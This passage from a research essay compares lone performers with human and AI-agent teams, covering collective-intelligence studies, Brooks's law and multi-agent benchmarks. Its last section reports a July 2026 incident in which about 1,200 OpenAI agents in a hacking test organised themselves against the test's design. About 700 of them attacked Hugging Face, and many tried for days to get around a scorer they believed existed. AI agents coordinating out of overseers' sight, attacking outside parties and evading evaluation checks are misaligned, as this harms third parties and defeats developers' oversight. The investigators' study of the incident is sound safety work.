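Timestamps on every move showed why. Groups lost a fairly constant amount of time because they kept exploring after finding their best arrangement and then took longer to agree to submit. The time they saved by reaching that arrangement sooner exceeded this loss only when the problem was complicated. Groups tried more arrangements than individuals did, and more varied ones, but didn't find better ones than the highest-scoring individuals. They failed to submit the best arrangement they had found about 14% of the time, compared with 6% for those individuals.

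These groups were faster but not more insightful. Division of labour may explain their speed, although Almaatouq and colleagues say that their data can't rule out other reasons, such as groups settling sooner for a good enough answer. A commercial solver could also do the whole job. The researchers ranked the problems by how long it took to find the best possible arrangement, whose score no team of any size could have beaten.

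### A general ability of groups

IQ tests are useful because people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. They called a group's general ability collective intelligence, or *c*. If *c* exists and depends little on how clever the members are, groups have an ability that a cleverer individual would not automatically replace.

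The researchers tested 699 people in 192 groups. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and bargaining over scarce resources. They then played draughts against a computer. The second study had 152 groups of two to five people, and their final task was an architectural design problem.

Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in the first study and 44% in the second. These percentages make the relationship between tasks sound stronger than it is. If every pair among *k* tasks has a correlation of *r*, one factor will account for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variation. That is 42% for five tasks with the first study's average correlation of 0.28, and 20% for five unrelated tasks.

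A group's *c* correlated more strongly with its result at draughts than its members' intelligence did. The correlation was 0.52 for *c*, 0.18 for the members' average intelligence and 0.13 for the cleverest member's, and neither of the two intelligence correlations was clearly different from zero. When 63 people worked on the design problem alone, their own intelligence did predict their performance, with a correlation of 0.33.

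Groups had a higher *c* if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and a lower one if a few people did most of the talking. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction didn't predict *c*.

Forty groups are too few to show that intelligence doesn't matter, because a measured correlation of 0.18 is then compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.47. The eyes test is also an imprecise measure, because many people score near the top of it, as *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* points out.

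Researchers outside Woolley's team have had trouble finding *c*. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and concluded that the data did not support a general factor that explains much across a wide range of group tasks. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. LSE Business Review's *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017) describes another failure to find the factor, in groups working online.

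*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) covers 19 samples with 1,359 groups. Every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the collective intelligence factor, *c*, had succeeded, but all the attempts by other researchers, seven of the 19 samples, had failed partly or completely. Across eight samples, *c* had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on a separate task, half of what Woolley and colleagues had found with draughts. The correlation for members' average IQ was lower still, at 0.06, but that figure comes from only five samples, and three earlier meta-analyses had put it at 0.28.

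The sharpest disagreement comes from Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, who tested 106 groups in Britain and India. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) reports that they found members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group IQ, which implies a correlation of about 0.9. Woolley and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 across both of their studies, which would account for about 2%.

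*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found strong support for *c*. The way a group worked together predicted *c* best, followed by the members' skill and the make-up of the group. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) reports that the way a group worked together was about twice as important as skill.

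Woolley co-wrote the analysis, and Rowe, Hattie and Munro object that it included only studies that used the team's own online tests. Most of the published work it left out had reached different conclusions. Two factors fit the data from their own experiment, with 85 students in 29 groups, better than one, though 29 groups are too few to settle the question. Riedl and Woolley have since moved partly away from the single-factor view. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), which used the same number of studies and groups as the analysis, found strong support for a hierarchical model with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning.

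How people work together therefore probably affects what they achieve, but it is much less certain that groups have a general ability separate from their members' intelligence. None of the groups studied by either side had a member as far above the rest as a superhuman system would be. Equal turns at speaking may help three people of similar ability, but a team that included a chess program would probably play worse if everyone took equal turns choosing the moves.

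### What working together costs

In the 1880s, the French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann measured how hard people pulled on a rope alone and in groups. In the figures usually quoted from his work, each member of a group of eight pulled 49% as hard as a person pulling alone, so the group's output equaled the pull of about 3.9 people working alone. Steiner later used the term "process losses" for the gap between a group's potential and its actual output, which here was the pull of about 4.1 people. A group of seven, at 56% each, pulled as hard in total as the group of eight.

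People pulling on a rope together might pull at slightly different moments, or they might not try as hard. A 1974 study of Ringelmann's result separated these causes by blindfolding people and making them think others were pulling behind them. They pulled less hard than when they knew they were alone, so reduced effort explained some of the loss. Copies of an AI might not share people's reasons for slacking, but they could still get their timing wrong.

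Mental work also has process losses. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now known as Brooks's law. Newcomers take up their trainers' time, somebody has to divide the work again, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. If each of *n* people must coordinate with all the others, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels between them. The last column below assumes that each channel takes five minutes a week.

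| People | Channels | Time each person spends per week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 minutes |
| 50 | 1,225 | about 4 hours |
| 500 | 124,750 | about 42 hours |

Five people would spend hardly any time talking, but 500 would spend the whole working week on it. If the 500 formed 50 teams of ten, and only the team leaders dealt with other teams, they would need just 3,475 channels. But a fact known in one team would then reach a worker in another only through two leaders, either of whom may leave out an important detail.

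Brooks also thought that a system's design should come from one mind, or from a very few that agree, because a design by committee loses its unity. He favoured a team organised like a surgical one, in which a chief programmer designs and writes the important parts while others test them, build tools and keep records. This gives some support to Soares and Yudkowsky, since it means that even a very large product may be better designed by one person. Brooks's chief programmer still had helpers, but a superhuman programmer could probably write her own tests and tools, and would lose only the time this took.

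### Why scientists work in teams

Despite these costs, scientists increasingly work in teams. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi, 2007) examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average science and engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Teams' papers also received more citations than solo papers, and the gap grew over the period. By the end, a team's paper in science and engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a solo one to receive at least 1,000 citations.

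Citations measure attention, which depends only partly on quality, and a team has more colleagues who know its members' work than a single author does. Scientists also choose when to work alone, so the comparison doesn't show how the same people would have done on the same problem separately. The growth of teams is stronger evidence, because the cost of telescopes and particle accelerators is unlikely to explain all of it. The share of mathematics papers with more than one author also rose, from 19% to 57%, and mathematicians need little equipment.

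Jones proposed an explanation in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Each generation of scientists has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study for longer, or learn a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest. Suppose a problem needs three fields, each of which takes eight years to learn. Someone who starts at 18 and learns all three will be 42 before she can begin work on the problem, while three specialists can begin at 26. If each field grows until it takes 12 years to learn, the lone scholar will begin at 54 and the specialists at 30. The specialists may prefer to divide the fields further and bring in more colleagues.

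This predicts that inventors will start later, specialise more and form larger teams as knowledge accumulates, and Jones found all three trends among American inventors. In a separate study of Nobel laureates and great inventors, he found that the age at which they made their notable contributions rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Cheaper communication and the pressure to publish may also have encouraged teamwork, but they explain the later start less well.

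Larger teams aren't better at everything. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They measured disruption by what later papers cite. If a paper opens a new direction, later papers tend to cite it without citing the earlier work it drew on, whereas if it extends existing work, they tend to cite both. The score is (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*), where *a* is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only the earlier work. If *a* is 60 and *b* and *c* are each 20, the paper scores 0.4.

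Papers' disruptiveness scores fell steadily as teams grew, by about 70 percentiles between one author and 50. The pattern also held when the same person worked in teams of different sizes, so it doesn't come only from different kinds of people choosing different kinds of team. The score depends on citing habits, since a paper that lists many famous earlier works gives later authors more chances to cite one of them. But the result fits Brooks's belief about design that coming up with a new idea often suits one person or a few, while developing it takes many.

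A team's mix of people may matter as well as its size. *Synergy, not size* (2025) found that a mix of disciplines strengthened the benefits of collaboration in 84% of the fields it studied. A mix of ages helped in biology and psychology but slightly hurt in political science. These effects were small, with none of the reported coefficients above 0.04.

### What changes for an AI that has read the literature

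The burden of knowledge is much lighter for an AI system that has read most of the scientific literature, because it doesn't have to choose a field. If scientists form teams mainly because nobody can learn enough alone, one system could replace the three specialists in the example above, and nobody would have to explain their field to anyone else. But the system would still lack the tacit knowledge that specialists never publish. Even after reading every paper in a field, it could misjudge which ones to believe, a skill specialists learn partly from years of seeing results fail to hold up.

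Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Participants developed ideas for real products, either alone or in pairs with one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. The researchers randomly gave some individuals and some pairs an AI assistant built on OpenAI's models of the time. Expert judges then rated the proposals. The conversion in the last column below assumes that ratings follow a bell curve.

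| Who worked on the proposal | Quality gain over one person without AI, in standard deviations | Where a typical proposal would rank among those by one person without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Two people without AI | 0.24 | 59th percentile |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 64th percentile |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 65th percentile |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and took about 16% less time than a person working alone without it. Adding a colleague to someone who already had AI raised average quality by only 0.02 standard deviations. Research staff working alone without AI tended to offer technical ideas and commercial staff tended to offer commercial ones, but people from both groups wrote balanced proposals when they had AI. Jones's theory would predict this if the AI supplied the knowledge that each person lacked.

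But pairs with AI were more likely than the others to produce proposals in the top tenth, so a second person still helped when the aim was an outstanding idea. The experiment also ended at the proposal stage, so nobody had to make the product, test it on customers or persuade a factory manager to change a production line. At those stages, colleagues do more than share what they know. The pairs hadn't worked together for long either, and an established team might have outperformed its individual members by more.

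Parallel work remains useful no matter how much one person has read. A medical trial may need nurses at 40 hospitals to examine patients in the same month, and one brilliant doctor can't replace them because she can visit only one hospital at a time. In the room-assignment experiment, working in threes helped most on the problems with the most parts to divide. A faster machine could do without this help when the work is all thinking, but speed alone wouldn't let it examine patients at 40 hospitals.

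Independent checking also keeps some of its value. Suppose that an author misses one error in five when she rereads her work, and that a colleague with different habits of mind also misses one in five. Together they miss one in 25. A machine that misses one in 100 would do better alone than the two of them together, but adding an equally good and independent checker would reduce its misses to one in 10,000. A more accurate system needs a second check less often, but it can still benefit from one when a mistake would do serious harm. The benefit shrinks if the second checker misses the same errors, as a copy of the machine might.

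Checking also serves people outside the group, as when shareholders pay for an audit. A more intelligent finance director would be harder to audit, and shareholders would have more reason to want an audit.

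## Experiments that compare one AI agent with several

AI researchers can build a team from copies of a single model, then give the team and one copy the same tasks, tools and computing budget. This avoids the differences between people that psychologists have to allow for when they compare a group with its best member. An agent in these experiments is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as a web search, reads the result and decides what to do next.

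Researchers usually arrange agents in one of four ways. In an independent team, each agent works alone and a final step combines their outputs. In a centralised team, a coordinating agent divides the task, assigns the parts, checks the results and writes the answer. A decentralised team has no coordinator, and its members read one another's work and argue until they agree. A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets its members message each other directly.

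### Six kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with all four kinds of team. (They are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who studied debate inside one model.) A version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. One model was no longer available for the last two sets, which left 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. A team normally had three working agents, and the single agent got extra rounds of reasoning to make up for having no partners.

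The table shows the average share of tasks completed, starting with the tasks that a single agent found hardest.

| Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information on the web | 32% | about 21% | 32% |
| Command-line computer jobs | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Financial analysis | 35% | about 55% | 63% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
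| Office tasks | 63% | about 56% | 62% |

In financial analysis, centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than single agents, a gain of 28 percentage points. In Minecraft, independent teams scored 70.0% lower than single agents, a loss of 40 percentage points. On average across all tasks and team arrangements, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

The records of individual attempts show why the results differ so much. To answer a question about a company, one member of a centralised team could read the news and regulations, another could read the company's official filings, and a third could assess the effects on its operations, while the coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to work through these sources one at a time and covered less material.

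Making a diorite wall in Minecraft takes three steps: look up the recipe, put six blocks of diorite in the right places, and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes a single step, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary. Kim and colleagues rate the Minecraft and financial tasks as almost equally complex, so complexity alone doesn't explain why teams did so well on the financial tasks and so badly in Minecraft. Financial questions divide into parts that agents can work on at the same time, whereas each step in Minecraft depends on the one before.

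### What a team loses

A team with a fixed budget has to use part of it for coordination. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns per task, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Kim and colleagues put the reasoning budget at about 4,800 tokens per task. Divided evenly across turns, that is about 670 tokens per turn for a single agent and 110 for a hybrid team.

Agents working as a team also lose information when they send each other messages. A single agent keeps everything it has seen in one continuous record, but a team member has to compress its findings into a message, and the recipient can't recover what was left out. This matters most when a late step depends on a detail from an early one.

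The single agent and the teams may not have had fully equal budgets. Kim and colleagues say they matched reasoning tokens, but they also report that a single agent had about three times as many successes per token as a centralised team, and five times as many as a hybrid one. This suggests that the matching left out some of the tokens that teams used to exchange messages, which would have favoured the teams.

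Coordination can also help agents catch mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate from the agents' working records that, compared with a single agent, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. A coordinator can reject a wrong figure that an independent team would pass into its answer.

These multiples measure the extra work that errors caused, not the number of wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% that single agents failed. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. A coordinator helped most with errors from overlooked information, which fell to 8.3% in centralised teams from a baseline of 15.8% to 25.2%. Messages between agents can therefore preserve information as well as lose it, if a coordinator combines it.

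### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues report that extra agents become harmful once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They derived this figure from a statistical model fitted to all 260 results. In the model, leaving aside other terms, the effect of extra agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236*P*, where *P* is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when *P* is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%, and negative when *P* is higher.

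The last three rows of the table broadly fit this prediction. Neither kind of team beat a single agent there, except that decentralised teams did 5.6% better on office tasks. The first three rows show that a low starting point doesn't guarantee a benefit. Centralised teams did much better than single agents in financial analysis, no better on web tasks and worse on command-line jobs.

The threshold is also imprecise. The 0.040 in the formula could plausibly be anything from −0.074 to 0.155. With the other number held fixed, that would put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The evidence for the pattern weakened when Kim and colleagues accounted for the similarity of results from the same set of tasks, with the p-value rising from 0.004 to 0.105. They call saturation their most robust finding, but a different estimate best survived this check.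 It shows that success rates are higher on tasks that a single agent already does well, which would be true whether or not partners helped.

Measuring gains as percentages of the starting score also exaggerates the decline. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time can improve by at most 186%, and one that succeeds 63% of the time by at most 59%.

The full model explains about 37% of the variation in unseen results (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler model with only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add little. The full model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but it was much worse at predicting success rates on an unfamiliar set of tasks. Engineers could reasonably use it to choose between arrangements for familiar work, but it is weak evidence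 for a general law.

### Extra attempts without a conversation

Many studies compare a team with one run of a single agent, so the team has more computation as well as more agents. Five agents that each answer twice produce ten answers, while the single agent produces one. The single agent would probably also do better, without any collaboration, if it could answer ten times and submit its most common answer.

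*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a single-author preprint, re-examined nine studies with this problem in mind. The clearest example is *Debate or vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), which tested 14 pairings of models and question sets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One run of one agent | 67.0% |
| Majority vote of five agents that never talk | 74.7% |
| Two-round debate among five agents | 71.5% |

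A vote among the debaters' five first answers, given before they had read each other's work, scored almost eight percentage points higher than a single run. Discussion then lowered the score by about three points, leaving debate 4.5 points ahead of a single run. Debate did better than the vote in six of the 14 pairings, tied in one and did worse in seven. Excluding one pairing, in which a small model's accuracy in arithmetic fell from 99% to 76%, the average loss from discussion was 1.6 points.

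Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a simple model to show how discussion can help weak agents and harm strong ones. For example, in each round a wrong agent might have a 30% chance of switching to the right answer, and a right agent a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one. If 60 of 100 agents start out right, 12 switch to the right answer and six switch to a wrong one, so 66 end the round right. If 90 start out right, three switch to the right answer and nine switch to a wrong one, leaving 84. In general, if wrong agents switch with probability *a* and right agents with probability *b*, discussion lowers accuracy when the starting accuracy is above *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 75% in this example.

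The break-even point would be 45% if wrong agents switched 0.82 times as often as right ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose that ratio to match Kim and colleagues' threshold and did not measure it. The model also keeps the switching rates fixed, but a more capable agent might be harder to persuade to abandon a correct answer. That would raise the break-even point, so discussion could still help at higher levels of accuracy.

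The nine studies contain 516 team configurations. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single run and the study also reported the result of sampling several answers. In 53 of these, the team did not beat the sampled answers. On average, teams scored 4.2 points lower than single agents that had repeated attempts or a matched budget. The exception was a study by Wunderlich and colleagues, in which debate beat voting by 1.3 points with comparable compute, and a method that combines several agents' answers beat voting by 2.7 points.

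The audit makes a good case that extra attempts explain many of the gains credited to teamwork. It can't show how often teams help, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and one study supplied 180 of the configurations. It used only the results on software bugs and command-line jobs from Kim and colleagues, leaving out the financial tasks where teams did best.

Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela (2026) compared single agents with teams that had the same number of tokens for thinking. Their paper's title claims that single agents "outperform" teams at multi-hop reasoning under this condition. Multi-hop questions, such as where the director of a particular film was born, need several linked facts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extracted 96 of their comparisons, in which teams scored 0.7 points lower on average but scored higher a third of the time.

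With only 100 tokens for thinking, teams led by 7.7 points, but that budget cut off the reasoning of both teams and single agents before it was complete. With 500 tokens or more, single agents led by about 1 to 3.5 points. "Outperform" is a strong word for such small differences, but there is no evidence here that partners added anything that more thinking couldn't.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. On 250 difficult multiple-choice questions, debate scored 1.5 points lower than voting when both used the same number of tokens, with a margin of error from 6.5 points lower to 3.5 higher. The debaters unanimously chose a wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five agents that never talked. Anyone who trusted unanimous answers would therefore have been misled much more often by the debaters.

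### When each agent knows something different

In most of these tests, every agent receives the same question and the same evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages between such agents can't add any information about the answer. The proof also covers agents with private evidence, as long as that evidence contains no information about the answer beyond what is in the shared evidence. Each message depends only on the agents' evidence and on random choices unrelated to the answer, and processing evidence can't create information that wasn't in it.

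The proof applies to an ideal reasoner that draws every possible conclusion from its evidence. Real models miss some conclusions, so a conversation can still help them reach ones they could have drawn from the evidence they already had. But a single agent might benefit as much from using the same computation to think for longer or try again. The proof doesn't show which would work better, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

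Things are different when the agents have different evidence. Suppose three agents each see one coin toss, and the question is whether the total number of heads is odd. An agent that knows the result of one toss, or even two, has only a 50% chance of being right, because an unseen toss can still make the total odd or even. Voting doesn't help, since it only combines three guesses, and a more intelligent agent that has seen one toss does no better than a less intelligent one. Only the three results together determine the answer, so the agents have to tell each other what they saw.

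Agents that have to share evidence may not do it well. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with 200 problems in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between four candidates. All five agents saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate. Six other facts favoured the right one, and each agent saw only two of them.

| Set-up | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | 92.5% |
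| Guessing at random | 25.0% |
| Debate with messages taken from other problems | 24.8% |
| Debate among the five agents | 18.2% |
| Vote of five | 7.7% |
| Vote of 30 | 1.0% |

Debate did better than voting, as expected when agents need each other's facts. The vote of 30 did worst because most agents favoured the wrong candidate, so counting more of their answers made that candidate more certain to win. But debate did worse than guessing, and worse than a debate in which the agents received irrelevant messages. Debate also used about 30 times as many tokens as the single agent with all the facts, and that agent was right five times as often.

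The agents failed partly because they didn't pass on what they knew. All five agents mentioned both of their private facts in only 6% of the problems. They also conformed to each other's answers. When an agent and its four partners all named the wrong candidate, the agent changed its mind only 4% of the time, compared with 63% when it received irrelevant messages.

The problem isn't confined to this model, though a larger one might do better. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites a 2026 study by Yuxuan Li, Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado that covered 15 models. Groups with divided information were right 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all of it was right 80.7%. When a company can give one agent all its information, that looks like the better choice. Collaborators matter more when the information can't be brought together, for example because it belongs to different owners or is too long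 for one agent to read.

### How many agents, and at what price

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, varied the number of copies of a language model working together from one to eight. The copies had different personalities and areas of expertise and spoke in turn for three rounds, after which the first copy wrote the answer. Models with about 70 billion parameters often did better as the group grew, up to a point, and then did worse. Models with about 7 billion parameters did worse as soon as the group grew beyond one copy.

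In one test, the larger Qwen2.5 model scored 61% in abstract algebra with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The researchers had padded the shorter conversations with irrelevant text to make them all the same length, so length alone can't explain the decline. But they asked only 17 questions per subject, three times each. The rise from two agents to four is six more correct answers out of 51, and the fall from four to eight is four fewer.

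These results suggest that a model has to be good enough to use its partners' messages, while Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a very good model gains little from having partners. If both are right, partners help models of intermediate ability most. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't show where that intermediate range begins or ends.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) looked for an equivalent of Brooks's law in teams of AI agents. They had between one and 32 agents build web applications such as an online shop and a library catalogue. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents.

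A team of eight used fewer tokens per agent than a single agent did, but total token use kept rising as agents joined, so the single agent used the fewest overall. The calculation left out the quality of the finished applications, so it doesn't show whether eight agents did the best work or whether the extra agents justified the extra tokens. Wu and colleagues also tried a version of Brooks's surgical team, with a coordinator and specialists who had limited contact with each other. Its quality and token use were similar to those of other team designs, but it took longer.

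Using many more tokens can be acceptable when the work is easy to divide among agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent sends others to search for different things at the same time, much like the financial task on which teams did so well. Kim and colleagues cite its estimate that such a system uses 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat. A client who needs a thorough market report quickly might gladly pay for the extra tokens. But a single agent with 15 times its usual token budget could also search for much longer, so a fair test would compare the team with that agent and measure how long each took.

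Teams of different models might do better than teams of copies of one model, because their members may make different mistakes. *MoCo* (2026) reports that models working together solved some problems in general knowledge, safety and coding that none of them could solve alone. This evidence for teamwork would be stronger if each model had had as many attempts as the team. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in the web-search task, centralised teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, and decentralised teams scored two points higher.

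*Compositional RL* (2026) found no clear relationship between how well large general-purpose models scored alone and how well they worked in combination. An AI system could therefore be superhuman alone but mediocre at working with others, unless its developers also trained it to do so.

### As the single agent improves

Kim and colleagues repeated the web-search test with three models newer than the original nine.

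| Model | One agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

The best single agent gained least from partners, as the 45% threshold would suggest. But none of the three agents scored above 45% alone, so the test couldn't show whether partners become harmful beyond that point. Comparing a single agent with the best of four teams also favours teams, because the highest of several scores is partly luck. The statistical model wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would be best for all three models, when they were not best for any of them.

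The pattern of smaller gains for better agents has therefore held so far, but only on one kind of task. The 45% figure remains untested for newer models in the range where it predicts harm. Epoch AI found that an agent able to delegate was no better at mathematics than a basic one, which is consistent with the pattern, but Epoch AI didn't look for a threshold.

In these experiments, the gain from partners saturates, but the single agent's own ability does not. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, success rose at a constant rate with an AI model's general ability over the range they tested. Better AI models performed better with or without a team, and on many tasks they benefited less from one.

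A success rate of 45% also depends on the task, so it doesn't correspond to any fixed level of intelligence. An agent that fixes 90% of small software bugs might complete only 5% of requests to write an entire operating system, and partners could become useful again if that larger job divides well. People tend to give harder work to better agents, so a superhuman system could do without partners on one job and need them on the next. Greater ability doesn't help with the coin problem, because an agent that has seen one coin still has to learn about the other two from somebody else.

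## What large groups of AI agents have done together

The teams in those experiments had at most a few dozen members, and researchers had told them to work together. In July 2026, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents organised themselves during a test in which OpenAI had meant each to work alone. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Earlier that year, two programmers at Anthropic had set groups of agents to work on large pieces of software, one with 16 agents and the other with up to 64.

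### A group that formed during a test

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing the July incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises are impossible to solve that way.

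One agent with an impossible exercise found a place where other agents could read what it wrote, and on the evening of 8 July it asked them for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

These agents were far more responsive than those in *Superminds Test*. They also shared what they knew, which the small models in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment mostly failed to do. By the investigators' automated count, the agents sent about 37,000 messages to share information or ideas, 19,000 to make requests, 7,000 to report results and 4,000 to coordinate.

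The 1,200 agents formed 719,400 possible pairs but sent only about 25,000 messages to particular recipients, so fewer than 4% of the pairs can have communicated directly. Otherwise they relied on a public board, where one post could reach every agent. This avoided most of the work of informing each other one by one, but it gave each agent a great deal to read.

### Owners, mailboxes and vetoes

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same exercise as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and it became a leading coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that took them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents that Wijk and colleagues traced, nine had received work that led back to this coordinator. Because the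 sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about one in six to nearly one in two.

Other agents sent the remaining 90% of assignments, so no single agent was in charge. When the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, different agents took over as its main coordinators and divided the others into specialised "lanes". More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in. Most don't seem to have needed orders. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 hoped to learn how the test scored their work, and only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour.

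The agents also developed rules for sharing things. An agent could become the "owner" of a file or tool, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate with a spare copy hesitated because only the owner was supposed to replace the file. It looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

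Mailboxes took longer to catch on. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, but it went unused. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, because the list of public messages had become too long to handle. Others copied the practice over the next day, and by 13 July mailboxes had received more than 19,000 messages. On the last day, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began using digital signatures to prove who they were.

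Evans and colleagues want developers to build institutions for agents, and these agents built simple ones themselves in five days. They could take the underlying ideas, such as owners, vetoes and signatures, from human writing, but they had to recognise when each would help and persuade one another to adopt it.

### Risks taken for the group

Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their chance of passing. In several cases, a coordinator appointed a "recruiter" to find agents with little computing budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One volunteer announced a risky experiment and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, other agents concluded that its run had ended permanently and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

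This willingness had limits. Many volunteers believed they had already failed their own exercise, so they had little to lose. One agent promised to take part, tried to postpone, and agreed only after another agent pressed it to keep its word. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment withdrew from it minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its own result too high. Even so, Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding, a common cause of process losses in human groups.

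They judge that the group reached milestones that even very long-lived single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached. One reason is that OpenAI's system shut each agent down when it submitted its answer, so the agent could not learn from anything that happened afterwards. When an experiment ended an agent's run, only the other agents could use the result. A more intelligent agent working alone would face the same problem. In this case, other copies were enough to solve it without human help.

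### What went wrong

The group wasted much of its effort. The leading coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts". One agent said it would go ahead with a risky plan unless somebody vetoed it, then waited only about 40 seconds. Another had asked everyone to leave its files alone but found that someone had overwritten them. Several agents confidently proposed theories about why their computers kept restarting, and others soon disproved those theories.

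The agents' largest mistake was a false belief that the whole group shared. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the data that the exercises required. But a paper they had read about the test led them to believe that a scorer would examine how they had obtained the data and disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have passed immediately by submitting what they had. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around an obstacle that did not exist, and they sent tens of thousands of messages without correcting the error. Because they were similar models that had read the same paper, they were poorly placed to notice it.

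Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including every main attack coordinator that the investigators had identified. The investigators think that something outside the group ended these runs, but they don't know what. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The loss of the coordinators may have contributed, but so may the loss of many ordinary members and the fact that the attack had produced little that helped with the test. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

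The agents ran on computing budgets that OpenAI supplied for the test. The group grew when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and the agents could not restart the runs that ended on 12 July. The incident differs in an important way from Karnofsky's scenario, in which copies pay for their own growth, but it supports his assumption that copies could coordinate.

### How reliable the account is

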